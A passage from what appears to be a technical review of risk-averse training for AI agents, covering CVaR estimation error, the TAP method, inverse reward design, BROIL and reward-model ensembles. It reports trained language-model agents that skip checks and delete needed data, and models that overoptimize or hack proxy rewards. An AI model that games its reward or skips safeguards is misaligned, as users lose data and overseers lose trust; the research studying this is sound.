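An agent that maximizes the average makes the right choice despite both errors. The cautious agent picks Q, the policy with real disasters, because Q has no bad outcomes under the proxy.

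Even mild caution leads to the wrong choice here. For α of at least 0.02, the proxy CVaR of P is 10 − 2.2/α, so the agent prefers Q at every α below about 0.73. At α = 0.05, false alarms in one of every 730 runs of P would be enough to make the agent choose Q. An agent that maximizes the average would switch to Q only if more than 2.7% of P's runs were false alarms.

VaR at α = 0.05 correctly picks P, by 10 to 7, because it ignores scores that occur in fewer than 5% of runs, but it would also ignore real disasters that were equally rare.

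The example depends on the reward's errors differing between policies. If false alarms had the same size and frequency under every policy, and the policies' other runs were as steady as these, all the scores would fall equally and the ranking would not change. The example also depends on the reward omitting Q's disasters entirely. Suppose the reward scored them at −20 instead of their true −100, and the alternative was a policy that always returns 6 and is scored accurately. Q would have a proxy mean of 6.46 and a proxy CVaR of −3.8, so the mean would favour Q and CVaR would correctly favour the alternative. Tail weighting can thus compensate for a harm that the reward underestimates, as long as the harm stays in the measured tail.

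False alarms can push real harms out of that tail. Suppose the reward wrongly scores 5% of a policy's runs at −100 and correctly scores another 4% at −50. The false alarms fill the whole tail at α = 0.05, so CVaR is −100 whether or not the agent prevents the real losses. An agent that maximized the average would gain by preventing them.

A measured CVaR can be correct even when the reward gives many individual runs the wrong score. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) states the bound in terms of the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, a policy might truly lose 100 in 2% of its runs, while the reward misses all of these losses and gives −100 to a different, harmless 2%. The two distributions are the same, so the distance is zero and the measured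 CVaR is correct. But an agent that trains on this reward will learn to avoid the harmless runs, and the large losses will then disappear from its measured tail while the real ones remain.

### Choosing the best-looking tail

Designers have to estimate a policy's distribution of returns from a limited number of runs, few of which fall in the tail. This produces errors even if the reward is correct, and choosing between policies based on these estimates makes the errors worse. Suppose each of ten policies truly fails in 1% of runs, and designers test each one 100 times. Any one policy has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 99%. Designers who choose the policy with the best estimated tail will almost always pick one that showed no failures in testing but is no safer than the others.

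This selection effect is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. It also affects estimated averages, but much less when they use the whole sample and aren't dominated by rare extreme runs. Other things being equal, it favours policies whose tails are hardest to estimate, because their estimates vary the most.

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, measured the effect in simulated financial markets where an investor built a portfolio from five assets. They based the returns on almost 25 years of monthly data for five American stock indices. In one market, returns followed a normal distribution. In the other two, each month had a 5% chance of a crash that hit all five assets together. Crash losses had an exponential tail in one of these and a heavier, power-law tail in the other.

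For each market, Lim and colleagues generated 50 price histories. The investor saw one history and chose the portfolio with the lowest CVaR in that history. CVaR here is a loss, so lower is better. Because they had built the market themselves, Lim and colleagues could calculate the portfolio's true CVaR. They did the same for a portfolio chosen for the lowest variance. With 50-month histories, the results had the following ranges, in percent per month.

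| Market | Lowest-CVaR portfolio: investor's estimate | Lowest-CVaR portfolio: true CVaR | Lowest-variance portfolio: true CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7–3.8 | 4.7–7.2 | 4.7–5.6 |
| Crashes with exponential tail | 1.9–47.1 | 22.0–111.2 | 23.0–23.9 |
| Crashes with power-law tail | 2.6–6.9 | 10.4–27.6 | 9.9–21.5 |

In the normal and power-law markets, the investor's highest risk estimate was below the lowest true risk of the portfolios chosen this way. Losses can exceed 100% because the investor could sell assets short. Part of the problem is that a 50-month history contains only two or three crashes on average, and about one history in 13 contains none.

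Lim and colleagues also estimated the CVaR of randomly drawn portfolios in the normal market, to separate the effect of selection from ordinary estimation error. Those estimates were slightly too low. The estimates for the optimized portfolios were generally much further below the true values, so most of their underestimation of risk came from selecting portfolios for low estimated CVaR.

In all three markets, an investor with 50 months of data who wanted a low CVaR did better by minimizing variance, which uses every month of the history. With 400 months of data, minimizing CVaR worked better in the power-law market. Portfolios chosen to minimize CVaR had a true CVaR of 9.9% to 11.8% there, compared with 9.8% to 15.8% for those chosen to minimize variance. But 400 months is more than 33 years, and Lim and colleagues note that risk managers rarely use data more than five years old.

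El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, repeated the exercise with ten stocks and 250 days of normally distributed returns, which leave 12.5 days in the worst 5%. Among portfolios with the same average daily return of 0.1%, the true CVaR ranged from 1.3% to 4%. They propose limiting the uncertainty in the estimates of a portfolio's mean and CVaR, to keep the investor from choosing a portfolio whose tail looks good only by chance. In their simulations, this brought portfolios closer, on average, to the best available combinations of risk and return.

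### How much data a tail needs

Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, studied estimation error without any selection. They drew ten million samples of daily losses from each of several known distributions and compared the estimated risk with the true risk. In one distribution, extreme losses become about 5.7 times rarer each time their size doubles. With 300 days of data from it, estimates of the average loss in the worst 2.5% of days ranged from 0.54 to 2.64 times the true value, leaving out the most extreme 1% of estimates. The range was 0.78 to 1.48 with ten years of data and 0.89 to 1.19 with 50 years. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that the estimators need about half a century of daily data before they behave as large-sample theory predicts.

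A later version of the paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2017), reports a range of 0.68 to 1.76 for the worst 10% of days and 0.42 to 3.42 for the worst 1%, using the same distribution and 300 days. A designer who chooses a smaller α to be more careful therefore also gets a less reliable estimate.

Danielsson and Zhou found a narrower range, 0.63 to 1.28, for the worst 1% of 300 days when they resampled real price records of American stocks. But resampling can't produce a day worse than the worst one on record, so it probably understates how far an estimate can fall short.

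Besbes and Rieger find that risk aversion also slows learning. In their model, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand, and they compare it with a shop that knows the distribution of demand. The best method's worst-case disadvantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the shop maximizes average profit, and 1/n^(1/4) when it optimizes CVaR, where n is the number of past observations. Halving the disadvantage therefore takes four times as much data in the first case and 16 times as much in the second. Part of the slowdown comes from how they define risk, which includes the chance of learning from an unrepresentative sample.

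### Why optimizing expected shortfall can still be robust

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, reach a more favourable conclusion about CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. They consider an investor who chooses the best position under a model X when the true model is Z. If g is the chosen position and ρ the risk measure, the investor believes the risk is ρ(g(X)), but it is actually ρ(g(Z)). They call the risk measure robust if the actual risk approaches the believed risk as Z gets closer to X. They prove for three standard investment problems that VaR is not robust and expected shortfall generally is.

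VaR fails because investors who optimize it choose positions that move losses into the part of the distribution it ignores. In one of the three problems, the investor can improve VaR without limit by accepting ever larger losses at a small enough probability, so no best position exists.

Such positions are very sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose an agent's model predicts that a policy loses 100 in 4.9% of runs and returns 10 in the rest. The policy's VaR at α = 0.05 is then 10, but if the true frequency of the loss is 5.1%, its VaR is −100. The same mistake moves CVaR only from −97.8 to −100, so a CVaR-maximizing agent would have rated the policy as terrible even with the mistaken model.

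Danielsson and Zhou, by contrast, recommend VaR for most practical purposes because its estimates are generally more precise. They compare the two measures on the same portfolio, whereas Embrechts and colleagues let the portfolio depend on the measure the investor is optimizing. So VaR can be easier to estimate for a given portfolio but more dangerous to optimize.

The poor results that Lim and colleagues found are also compatible with the robustness proof. Embrechts and colleagues ask whether the gap between actual and believed risk disappears as the model error shrinks to zero. Lim and colleagues measured the gap after 50 months, when the model error is still large. Under the 1/α bound with α = 0.05, the gap can be as much as 20 times the model error, but it still shrinks to zero as the error does.

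The bound also shows roughly how accurate a reward must be. If the average error is at most ε for every policy, the policy with the highest proxy CVaR has a true CVaR within 2ε/α of the best available. At α = 0.05, guaranteeing a result within one point of the best requires an average error of at most 0.025, compared with 0.5 for an agent that maximizes the mean.

Embrechts and colleagues note an exception to their own result, which is that expected shortfall can lose its robustness if a small change to the model can make the tails so heavy that the expected loss is infinite. They mention that such models occur in work on banks' operational losses and the economics of climate change.

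An agent trained in a simulator can collect far more runs than an investor can collect months of data, so it can largely overcome the shortage that Lim and colleagues describe. But extra runs only bring the estimated CVaR closer to the true CVaR of the proxy return. After a million runs of policy P, the agent would have a very precise estimate of P's proxy CVaR, which is −34, and it would still choose Q.

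## The view that risk aversion prevents rare harms that the reward does count

The objections so far concern rewards that omit a harm or score it wrongly. Supporters of risk-averse training argue that even when the reward does penalize a harm, an agent can learn to ignore the penalty, because the harm is rare and a shortcut that usually works raises the average reward.

In a simulated chase in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), danger zones give a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. The average reward is zero, so a planner that maximizes the average has no reason to avoid them, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is −90. In a maze from *Return Capping* (2025), the shortest path to the goal crosses a guarded zone with a random penalty. The best policy for the average takes that path, while the best policy for CVaR takes a longer path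 around the zone.

*TAP* applies the argument to language-model agents that carry out ordinary requests. A user may ask an agent to free up disk space, and the agent may delete files the user still needs. Nothing in the request reveals the danger, so the agent has to check before it acts, and checking takes extra steps. Suppose that acting directly earns r₀ but loses Δ with probability p, while checking first always earns r₀ − δ. An agent that maximizes the average checks only if

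δ ≤ p · Δ

An agent that maximizes entropic risk checks if

δ ≤ (1/κ) · log(1 − p + p · exp(κΔ)), where κ = −β

With p = 0.1, Δ = 1.5 and β = −2, an agent that maximizes average reward will give up at most 0.15 in reward to run a check, while a risk-averse agent will give up as much as 0.53. If a check lowers reward by 0.3, only the risk-averse agent runs it, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. If harm is certain (p = 1), both limits equal Δ, so maximizing the average is enough to teach an agent to refuse requests that are harmful in themselves.

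The agent that skips the check is right about the average, but whether the check is worth 0.3 depends on who bears the loss. A company that runs the agent a million times a day can absorb the average loss, while a customer whose files the agent deletes loses all of them. *TAP* uses the customer's perspective and assumes that people are averse to rare losses.

### How tail-aware post-training works

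The method, tail-aware post-training or TAP, modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard way of training language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO runs the agent several times on the same request, 32 times in these experiments, and compares the rewards. It converts each reward r into a standardized score, where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group:

z = (r − r̄) / σ

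This score is the run's advantage. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. TAP replaces z with

advantage = 1 − G · w, where w = exp(βz) / Σ exp(βz)

The sum covers all G runs in the group. The weight w rises exponentially as the reward falls. The researchers set β to −2 throughout.

A group of ten runs with the payoffs above and r₀ = 1 illustrates the difference. Eight runs act directly and succeed, for a reward of 1 each. One acts directly and does harm, for a reward of −0.5, and one checks first, for a reward of 0.7.

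| Behaviour | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Acts directly and succeeds (8 runs) | +0.40 | +0.99 |
| Acts directly and does harm (1 run) | −2.94 | −8.85 |
| Average of all nine direct runs | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Checks first (1 run) | −0.27 | +0.95 |

GRPO discourages the check because the check earned less than the group's average. TAP puts over 98% of the weight on the harmful run, so the check gets almost the same positive advantage as a success, and acting directly comes out with a slightly negative advantage. An agent can't avoid the tail by doing nothing, because a refusal also earns a low reward.

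Standardizing the rewards first matters because runs become more alike as training proceeds. Suppose two rewards in a group lie two standard deviations (2σ) apart. If TAP used raw rewards, the worse run would get 7.4 times the weight of the better one when σ is 0.5, but only 1.2 times when σ has fallen to 0.05. As its risk aversion faded, TAP would turn into GRPO. With standardized rewards, the ratio stays at about 55.

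This fix weakens the argument from the user's preferences. *TAP* describes β as the user's aversion to risk, but dividing by σ makes the effective value β/σ. That value goes from −4 to −40 as σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, yet how much a user minds losing a file doesn't depend on how similar the training runs are. The proof that risk-averse training picks the policy the user would choose assumes a fixed utility function, so it doesn't strictly cover the standardized method.

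### Results on three language models

*TAP* introduces SafeTask, a benchmark with 918 training tasks and 377 test tasks in simulated business settings. In one test task, a retailer asks the agent to retire three old pricing tables. In 10% of episodes, which *TAP* calls the risky world, a nightly job still uses the tables, and they hold 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. In the other 90%, the safe world, deleting the tables does no damage. The agent can take the shortcut and delete all three in one call, or take the careful path and first call a tool that looks for anything that depends on them.

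They also adapted CAPE-Bench, a set of paired tasks that differ only in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file, which decides whether the requested action breaks a rule. The table gives the percentage of risky-world episodes in which the agent did harm. The cautious prompt is an instruction to check that an action is safe before changing or deleting data. The model given this prompt had no further training.

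| Benchmark and model | Before training | Cautious prompt | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 66.5 |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 80.0 | 99.3 | 81.6 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 99.0 | 56.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 35.5 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 | 37.6 | 86.1 | 27.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 | 51.4 | 98.6 | 25.4 |

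GRPO made every model more dangerous than before training. The untrained models sometimes checked first, and GRPO trained them to stop. TAP reduced harm in all six cases, and on SafeTask the TAP-trained models still completed 94% to 99% of tasks in the safe world. On a third benchmark, which simulates customer service for a shop, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 51.2% of risky episodes before training, 55.2% after GRPO and 3.1% after TAP.

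The benefit varies widely. TAP lowered OLMo's harm on SafeTask by only about three percentage points, and the cautious prompt did slightly better without any training. Even Qwen3-8B still did harm in two-thirds of risky episodes on SafeTask. Across 16 runs of the same request at the normal hazard rate, it did harm at least once 59.8% of the time, down from 81.2% before training. Its perfect result on CAPE-Bench comes from 32 test pairs built from four templates, which the researchers chose partly because the untrained model already checked some of the time. Each result comes from a single training run, except for TAP with Qwen3-8B on SafeTask, which the researchers trained three times.

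The researchers also kept a task in SafeTask only if the shortcut earned 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe path but did at least 0.25 worse in the worst quarter of outcomes. On CAPE-Bench they set the penalty for checking so that the shortcut came out 0.10 ahead on average. The results therefore show what each method does when the average and the worst outcomes favor different choices, but not how often that happens in real work.

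In a smaller experiment, caution lowered the average return. The researchers had both methods choose among American stocks, Treasury bills and cash using historical returns. GRPO settled on stocks, which averaged 12.2% a year, and TAP settled on Treasury bills, which averaged 3.3%, a choice too cautious for many investors. When the methods chose a planting date for maize, both found the date that was best on average and in the worst case.

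SafeTask's reward and its harm score come from the same rules, applied to the state of the simulated environment. Within that simulation the score is exact by construction, so it has none of the false alarms or missed harms that tail weighting can magnify. On CAPE-Bench, the benchmark's own checker determines what counts as a violation, and the training reward penalized violations under the same labels. The experiments therefore test whether an agent learns to avoid the harms its reward penalizes, but not whether the reward penalizes the right harms.

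### Why larger penalties did not have the same effect

Raising the penalty so that rare harm would affect the average still left the models on SafeTask more harmful than before training. The researchers kept GRPO and multiplied every negative reward by four or eight. The three models then did harm in 98.0% to 99.3% of risky episodes with the fourfold penalty and 94.3% to 95.9% with the eightfold penalty. A version of GRPO with an explicit limit on the rate of harm did no better, at 96.8% to 99.1%.

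GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels most of the effect of a larger penalty. In a group of 32 runs with one harmful run, that run's advantage cannot fall below about −5.6, however large the penalty. The penalty has no effect on advantages in groups without a harmful run. For example, in a group with nine direct successes and one check, the check gets an advantage of −3 whatever the penalty for harm.

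TAP penalizes the check even more in such a group, giving it −8.9. The method therefore needs most groups to contain a harmful run. With 32 runs per group and a hazard in 10% of runs, 97% of groups include at least one risky episode. On CAPE-Bench, the researchers raised the share of risky episodes during training to 40% and adjusted the weights to compensate.

Larger penalties thus fail partly because of how GRPO works. In the earlier example, an agent that maximizes the plain average would check once Δ exceeded 3, twice its original value. *TAP* acknowledges that a larger penalty could work with raw rewards, but doesn't test it with an agent that maximizes their average. SafeTask's penalties are also modest. The median score for an irreversible catastrophe is −0.70, while a completed task earns 1 before deductions for tool calls. Some of what TAP corrects may be small penalties for harm,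 which designers could increase.

Risk aversion can also compensate for a reward that penalizes a harm too little. With β = −2, the agent in the example checks when Δ exceeds about 1.1, instead of 3.

### Risk-averse training for text

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) had already tried risk-averse training on language models that only write text. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* added CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. The algorithm scores a batch of texts and at first updates the model on the whole batch, so that the model also learns from good texts. It then gradually narrows the selection to the lowest-scoring fraction α.

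They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews as positively as possible. For the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The risk-averse model also produced less toxic text on two other datasets.

Off-the-shelf classifiers scored sentiment and toxicity. Chaudhary and colleagues call these scores "environment rewards", which suggests that the same classifiers supplied the training reward. One of their samples shows that such a score can miss incoherence. The opening called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic", and the score rose from −2.99 to 0.69 even though the review made little sense.

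Later work gives designers more control over which part of the distribution counts. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm, and limits the average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare the distribution of costs with that of a reference model, quantile by quantile, and require a minimum weighted improvement. The weights correspond to a spectral risk measure:

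spectral risk = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and w(q) is a weight that never falls as the cost rises. Equal weights give the mean, and equal weights on only the highest costs give CVaR.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B and scored the responses with the cost model used in training. It classified 93% of responses as safe with Safe RLHF, 97% with the CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights, and 88% with weights that imitate VaR. The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost.

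The difference was smaller when a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. It rated the CVaR version's answer better in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's better in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Both figures varied by about seven percentage points between training runs. Two other versions, which weight the tail more smoothly, beat Safe RLHF by eight to ten points.

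Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so that an operator can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. In their main tests, they trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at five levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9. At α = 0.2, which was not one of the five, the worst fifth of its responses had an average safety score of 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that level and −2.83 for the untrained model.

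These scores come from reward and cost models of the kind the training optimized. Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4, as a judge. On the safety task at α = 0.2, Gemma 4 chose the model trained only for that level in 56.4% of comparisons and never chose the untrained one. The researchers list their reliance on reward models as a limitation and recommend human evaluation.

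In much of this work, similar behaviour does well both on average and in the tail. On Liu and colleagues' safety task, a model trained at α = 0.1 beat one trained at α = 0.9 even on the average of the worst 80% of responses, scoring 9.14 against 8.74. On film reviews, the less cautious model won. When similar behaviour is best for both the average and the tail, risk aversion can help by concentrating training on cases the model handles badly. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) found the same benefit with simulated robots in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*. In five of six environments, giving more weight to bad runs lowered the penalty incurred for accidents and raised the total reward, and a milder weighting did so in the sixth. Only the experiments in *TAP* directly test the stronger claim that training on the average removes a precaution which risk aversion would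 keep.

### What if the reward did not penalize the hazard?

In all of these language-model and robot experiments, the reward or a separate cost score penalized the hazard. In the earlier example, suppose the reward counts only part of the loss of 1.5, and a check still lowers the reward by 0.3. An agent with β = −2 checks only if the reward counts at least 74% of the loss. As the agent becomes more risk-averse, the required share falls towards 20%, where the counted loss equals the 0.3 lost by checking. Below 20%, no amount of risk aversion makes checking worthwhile, and the reward counts none of an omitted harm. Counting the harm doesn't guarantee success. In a simulated navigation task, none of the 17 configurations that Tetteh and Fleming compared met their limit on tail cost.

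Risk-averse training could even remove a precaution that the agent already takes. If the reward scored the harmful run in the group of ten as a success, the group would contain nine rewards of 1 and one of 0.7. The check would have an advantage of −3 under GRPO and −8.9 under TAP, so both methods would train the agent to stop checking. *TAP* shows that when a group contains only two reward levels, risk weighting can change the size of the update but not its direction.

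A direct test would train a risk-averse agent and an average-maximizing agent on the same tasks, record a hazard without penalizing it, and compare how often each agent caused it. Safety Gym, the simulator that Markowitz and colleagues used, would suit this test because it logs accidents but leaves them out of the reward. They added a penalty, and their figures for agents trained without it come from standard algorithms.

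Researchers could also adapt work on language-model agents. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) measures "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but causes damage along the way, for example by deleting unrelated files. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and uses a language model to score the two separately. Making the helpfulness training risk-averse would show whether caution about helpfulness also preserves safety. No one appears to have published a test of a risk-averse agent facing a hazard that its reward does not penalize.

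The calculation above assumes that the agent learns to avoid a hazard only through the penalty for that hazard. But it might learn a general habit of checking from the penalized hazards, and so avoid unpenalized ones too. SafeTask can't test this as it stands, because its test tasks use the same ten kinds of hazard as its training tasks. Removing the penalty for five of the ten during training, and then measuring harm from all ten, would show whether the habit carries over.

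## The view that agents should be risk-averse about the reward itself

An agent with a single reward function has no reason to avoid a hazard that the function omits. Some researchers therefore give the agent many candidate reward functions, all consistent with what people have told it, and have it avoid plans that would be bad under some of them. The agent is then averse to uncertainty about the reward function rather than to risk in the outcomes.

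Suppose designers test a delivery robot on grass and dirt, and it later meets a surface they never thought about. The proxy reward has no term for this surface. It is 10 for the short route across the surface and 7 for a detour over dirt. Each route earns the same proxy reward on every run, so VaR, CVaR and entropic risk also come to 10 and 7, and a robot that is averse to outcome risk crosses the surface.

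Now suppose the robot considers three candidates, which agree about grass and dirt but not about the new surface.

| Candidate reward | Credence | Crossing | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surface is harmless | 0.8 | 10 | 7 |
| The surface costs 50 | 0.1 | −40 | 7 |
| The surface earns 50 | 0.1 | 60 | 7 |
| Mean over candidates | | 10 | 7 |
| CVaR over candidates, α = 0.1 | | −40 | 7 |

The mean still favours crossing, because the possible loss and gain cancel. A robot that applies CVaR across the candidates takes the detour at every α below about 0.94, although nobody told it that the surface was dangerous. It would also take the detour if the surface were in fact valuable.

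### Inverse reward design

The candidates and their credences have to come from somewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive them from the proxy. They treat the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer wanted, and assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If w is a candidate for the true reward, then

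P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(proxy))

φ(proxy) lists how much of each feature, such as grass, an agent encounters on average when it optimizes the proxy in the training environment, so w·φ(proxy) is its average return according to w. β sets how reliably the designer picks good proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the credence in each candidate:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(proxy)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies that the designer could have written.

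For example, suppose the designer could have written only two proxies. One leads the robot around a lawn and the other leads it across four cells of grass, and the routes are otherwise alike. With β = 1, a designer who wants each cell of grass to have a reward of −1 writes the first proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%, while a designer who wants a reward of +1 writes it with probability 2%. The first proxy is therefore strong evidence that grass is bad. But neither route touches lava, so the designer's view of lava doesn't affect which proxy they write, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

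Z(w) takes a lot of computation because the robot must solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy as β demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment and applies a standard method for inferring rewards from them.

The robot then draws a sample of candidates from the posterior, meaning the updated credences, and picks the route whose worst score under any of them is highest:

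best route = the route that maximizes min over w of w·φ(route)

A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step, so different candidates can supply the worst case for different cells. It worked substantially better in tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the whole-route version needs one sampled candidate that is pessimistic about every type of terrain.

Planning for the worst case also depends on where each candidate reward sets its zero. In the table, adding 100 to both routes under the candidate that gives the surface a penalty of 50 does not change which route scores higher under that candidate. But the worst scores become 10 for crossing and 7 for the detour, so the robot crosses. Measuring every candidate's scores against a common reference fixes this, and the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best as the reference.

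Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of grass, dirt, lava and targets. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava. They measured how often a robot using their method entered lava, compared with one that took the proxy literally.

In the simpler experiments, the robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had no reason to give it a sensible weight. The robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava, while the cautious one went around it. In another version, two sensors agreed in training, but on the test maps one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as a target. A reward based on either sensor would have explained the designer's choice equally well, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

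The harder experiments had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer either fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, or trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target and attached a reward to each label. With the raw numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as it had with a lava feature. With the classifier, all methods did worse. The classifier had to give every lava cell one of its three labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target.

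### Balancing the average and the tail

A robot that plans for the worst candidate ignores how likely that candidate is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that such planning can be far too timid. A car might never merge onto a busy road, and a vacuuming robot might avoid a patch of red floor because it could be lava. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy π that maximizes

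λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, and ψ is the policy's average return under it. At λ = 1 the agent considers only the mean over candidates, and at λ = 0 only the worst tail. For the delivery robot described earlier, with α = 0.1, crossing scores 50λ − 40, so the robot crosses only if λ exceeds 0.94.

BROIL averages over runs before it applies CVaR, so it gives no extra weight to a failure that is rare under every candidate reward function. Making the agent averse to rare failures too would require a second risk measure.

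ψ can also be the policy's return minus the return of the person who demonstrated the task. The agent then looks for a policy that would compare well with the demonstrator's behaviour under most plausible rewards. This solves the problem of where each candidate sets its zero, because adding the same amount to both returns leaves the difference unchanged.

Brown and colleagues first tried BROIL on a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. At each stage, the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but could be very expensive, especially for an old machine. They drew 2,000 candidate rewards and applied CVaR to the worst 1%. The agent that maximized the mean never replaced anything, while the agent that considered only the tail sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always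 did in the fourth. Agents that weighed both the mean and the tail gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail.

In the second experiment, the agent learned from a demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator walked to the exit over white cells, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. From a corner the demonstration didn't cover, the agent that maximized the mean took a shortcut through red cells. The agent that compared itself with the demonstrator and considered only the worst 5% of candidate reward functions avoided red entirely. When that agent used plain returns instead of the comparison, it crossed a single red cell, because white cells might also be penalized and the longer route crosses more of them.

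BROIL did better, both on average and in the tail, than two earlier methods, one that maximized worst-case performance and one that ignored risk. However, Brown and colleagues measured performance across the same posterior that BROIL had optimized. The experiment therefore shows that the agent guards well against risk across its candidate reward functions, but not that the true reward was among them.

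The original algorithm needs a full model of the environment and a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both restrictions. The agent scores each practice run under every candidate reward function, finds the candidates under which it is doing worst, and gives those extra weight in the next update. This requires more computation but no extra practice runs.

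### Ensembles of reward models

Nobody can list the features that make an answer from a language model good, so a posterior over feature weights is rarely available. Researchers instead train several reward models and take their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared two cautious ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ:

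- Worst case: the lowest of the scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the mean of the scores minus λ times their variance.

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, because of the single score of 7. But its worst-case score is 2, and its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The second answer scores 2.5 under both of these cautious rules, so both rank it higher.

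Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained ensembles of five smaller models on its preferences. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters. They optimized against the small models and watched for overoptimization, where the small models' scores keep rising while the large model's score falls.

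In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the highest-scoring one. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but using the mean did when the preferences were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised final quality by up to about 30% when the preferences were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy.

Training the language model by reinforcement learning was a harder test, in which the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues eliminated the rest by adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which made the answers noticeably worse.

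These experiments are from 2023 and used a language model with only 1.4 billion parameters, but the reason ensembles can fail doesn't depend on model size. The lowest score is safe only if at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overrate the answer. If each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% of cases when the errors all come from the same flaw in the data. Coste and colleagues trained their five models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the layer that produces the score and the order of the training examples.

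### Guarding against every reward that correlates with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every possible reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, rather than a list of candidates. The correlation is measured over the states and actions that a base policy visits, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The agent maximizes its return under the worst reward in this set.

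The worst case has an exact formula. Rescale all rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Any reward in the set is then r times the proxy P plus √(1 − r²) times some other quantity U that is uncorrelated with P. The worst U is the one that most penalizes whatever the new policy does differently from the base policy, apart from what the proxy already measures. The return under the worst reward is

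r · E[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[P]²)

E[P] is the new policy's average proxy reward. χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite, because a reward that scores this behaviour arbitrarily badly can still have the required correlation.

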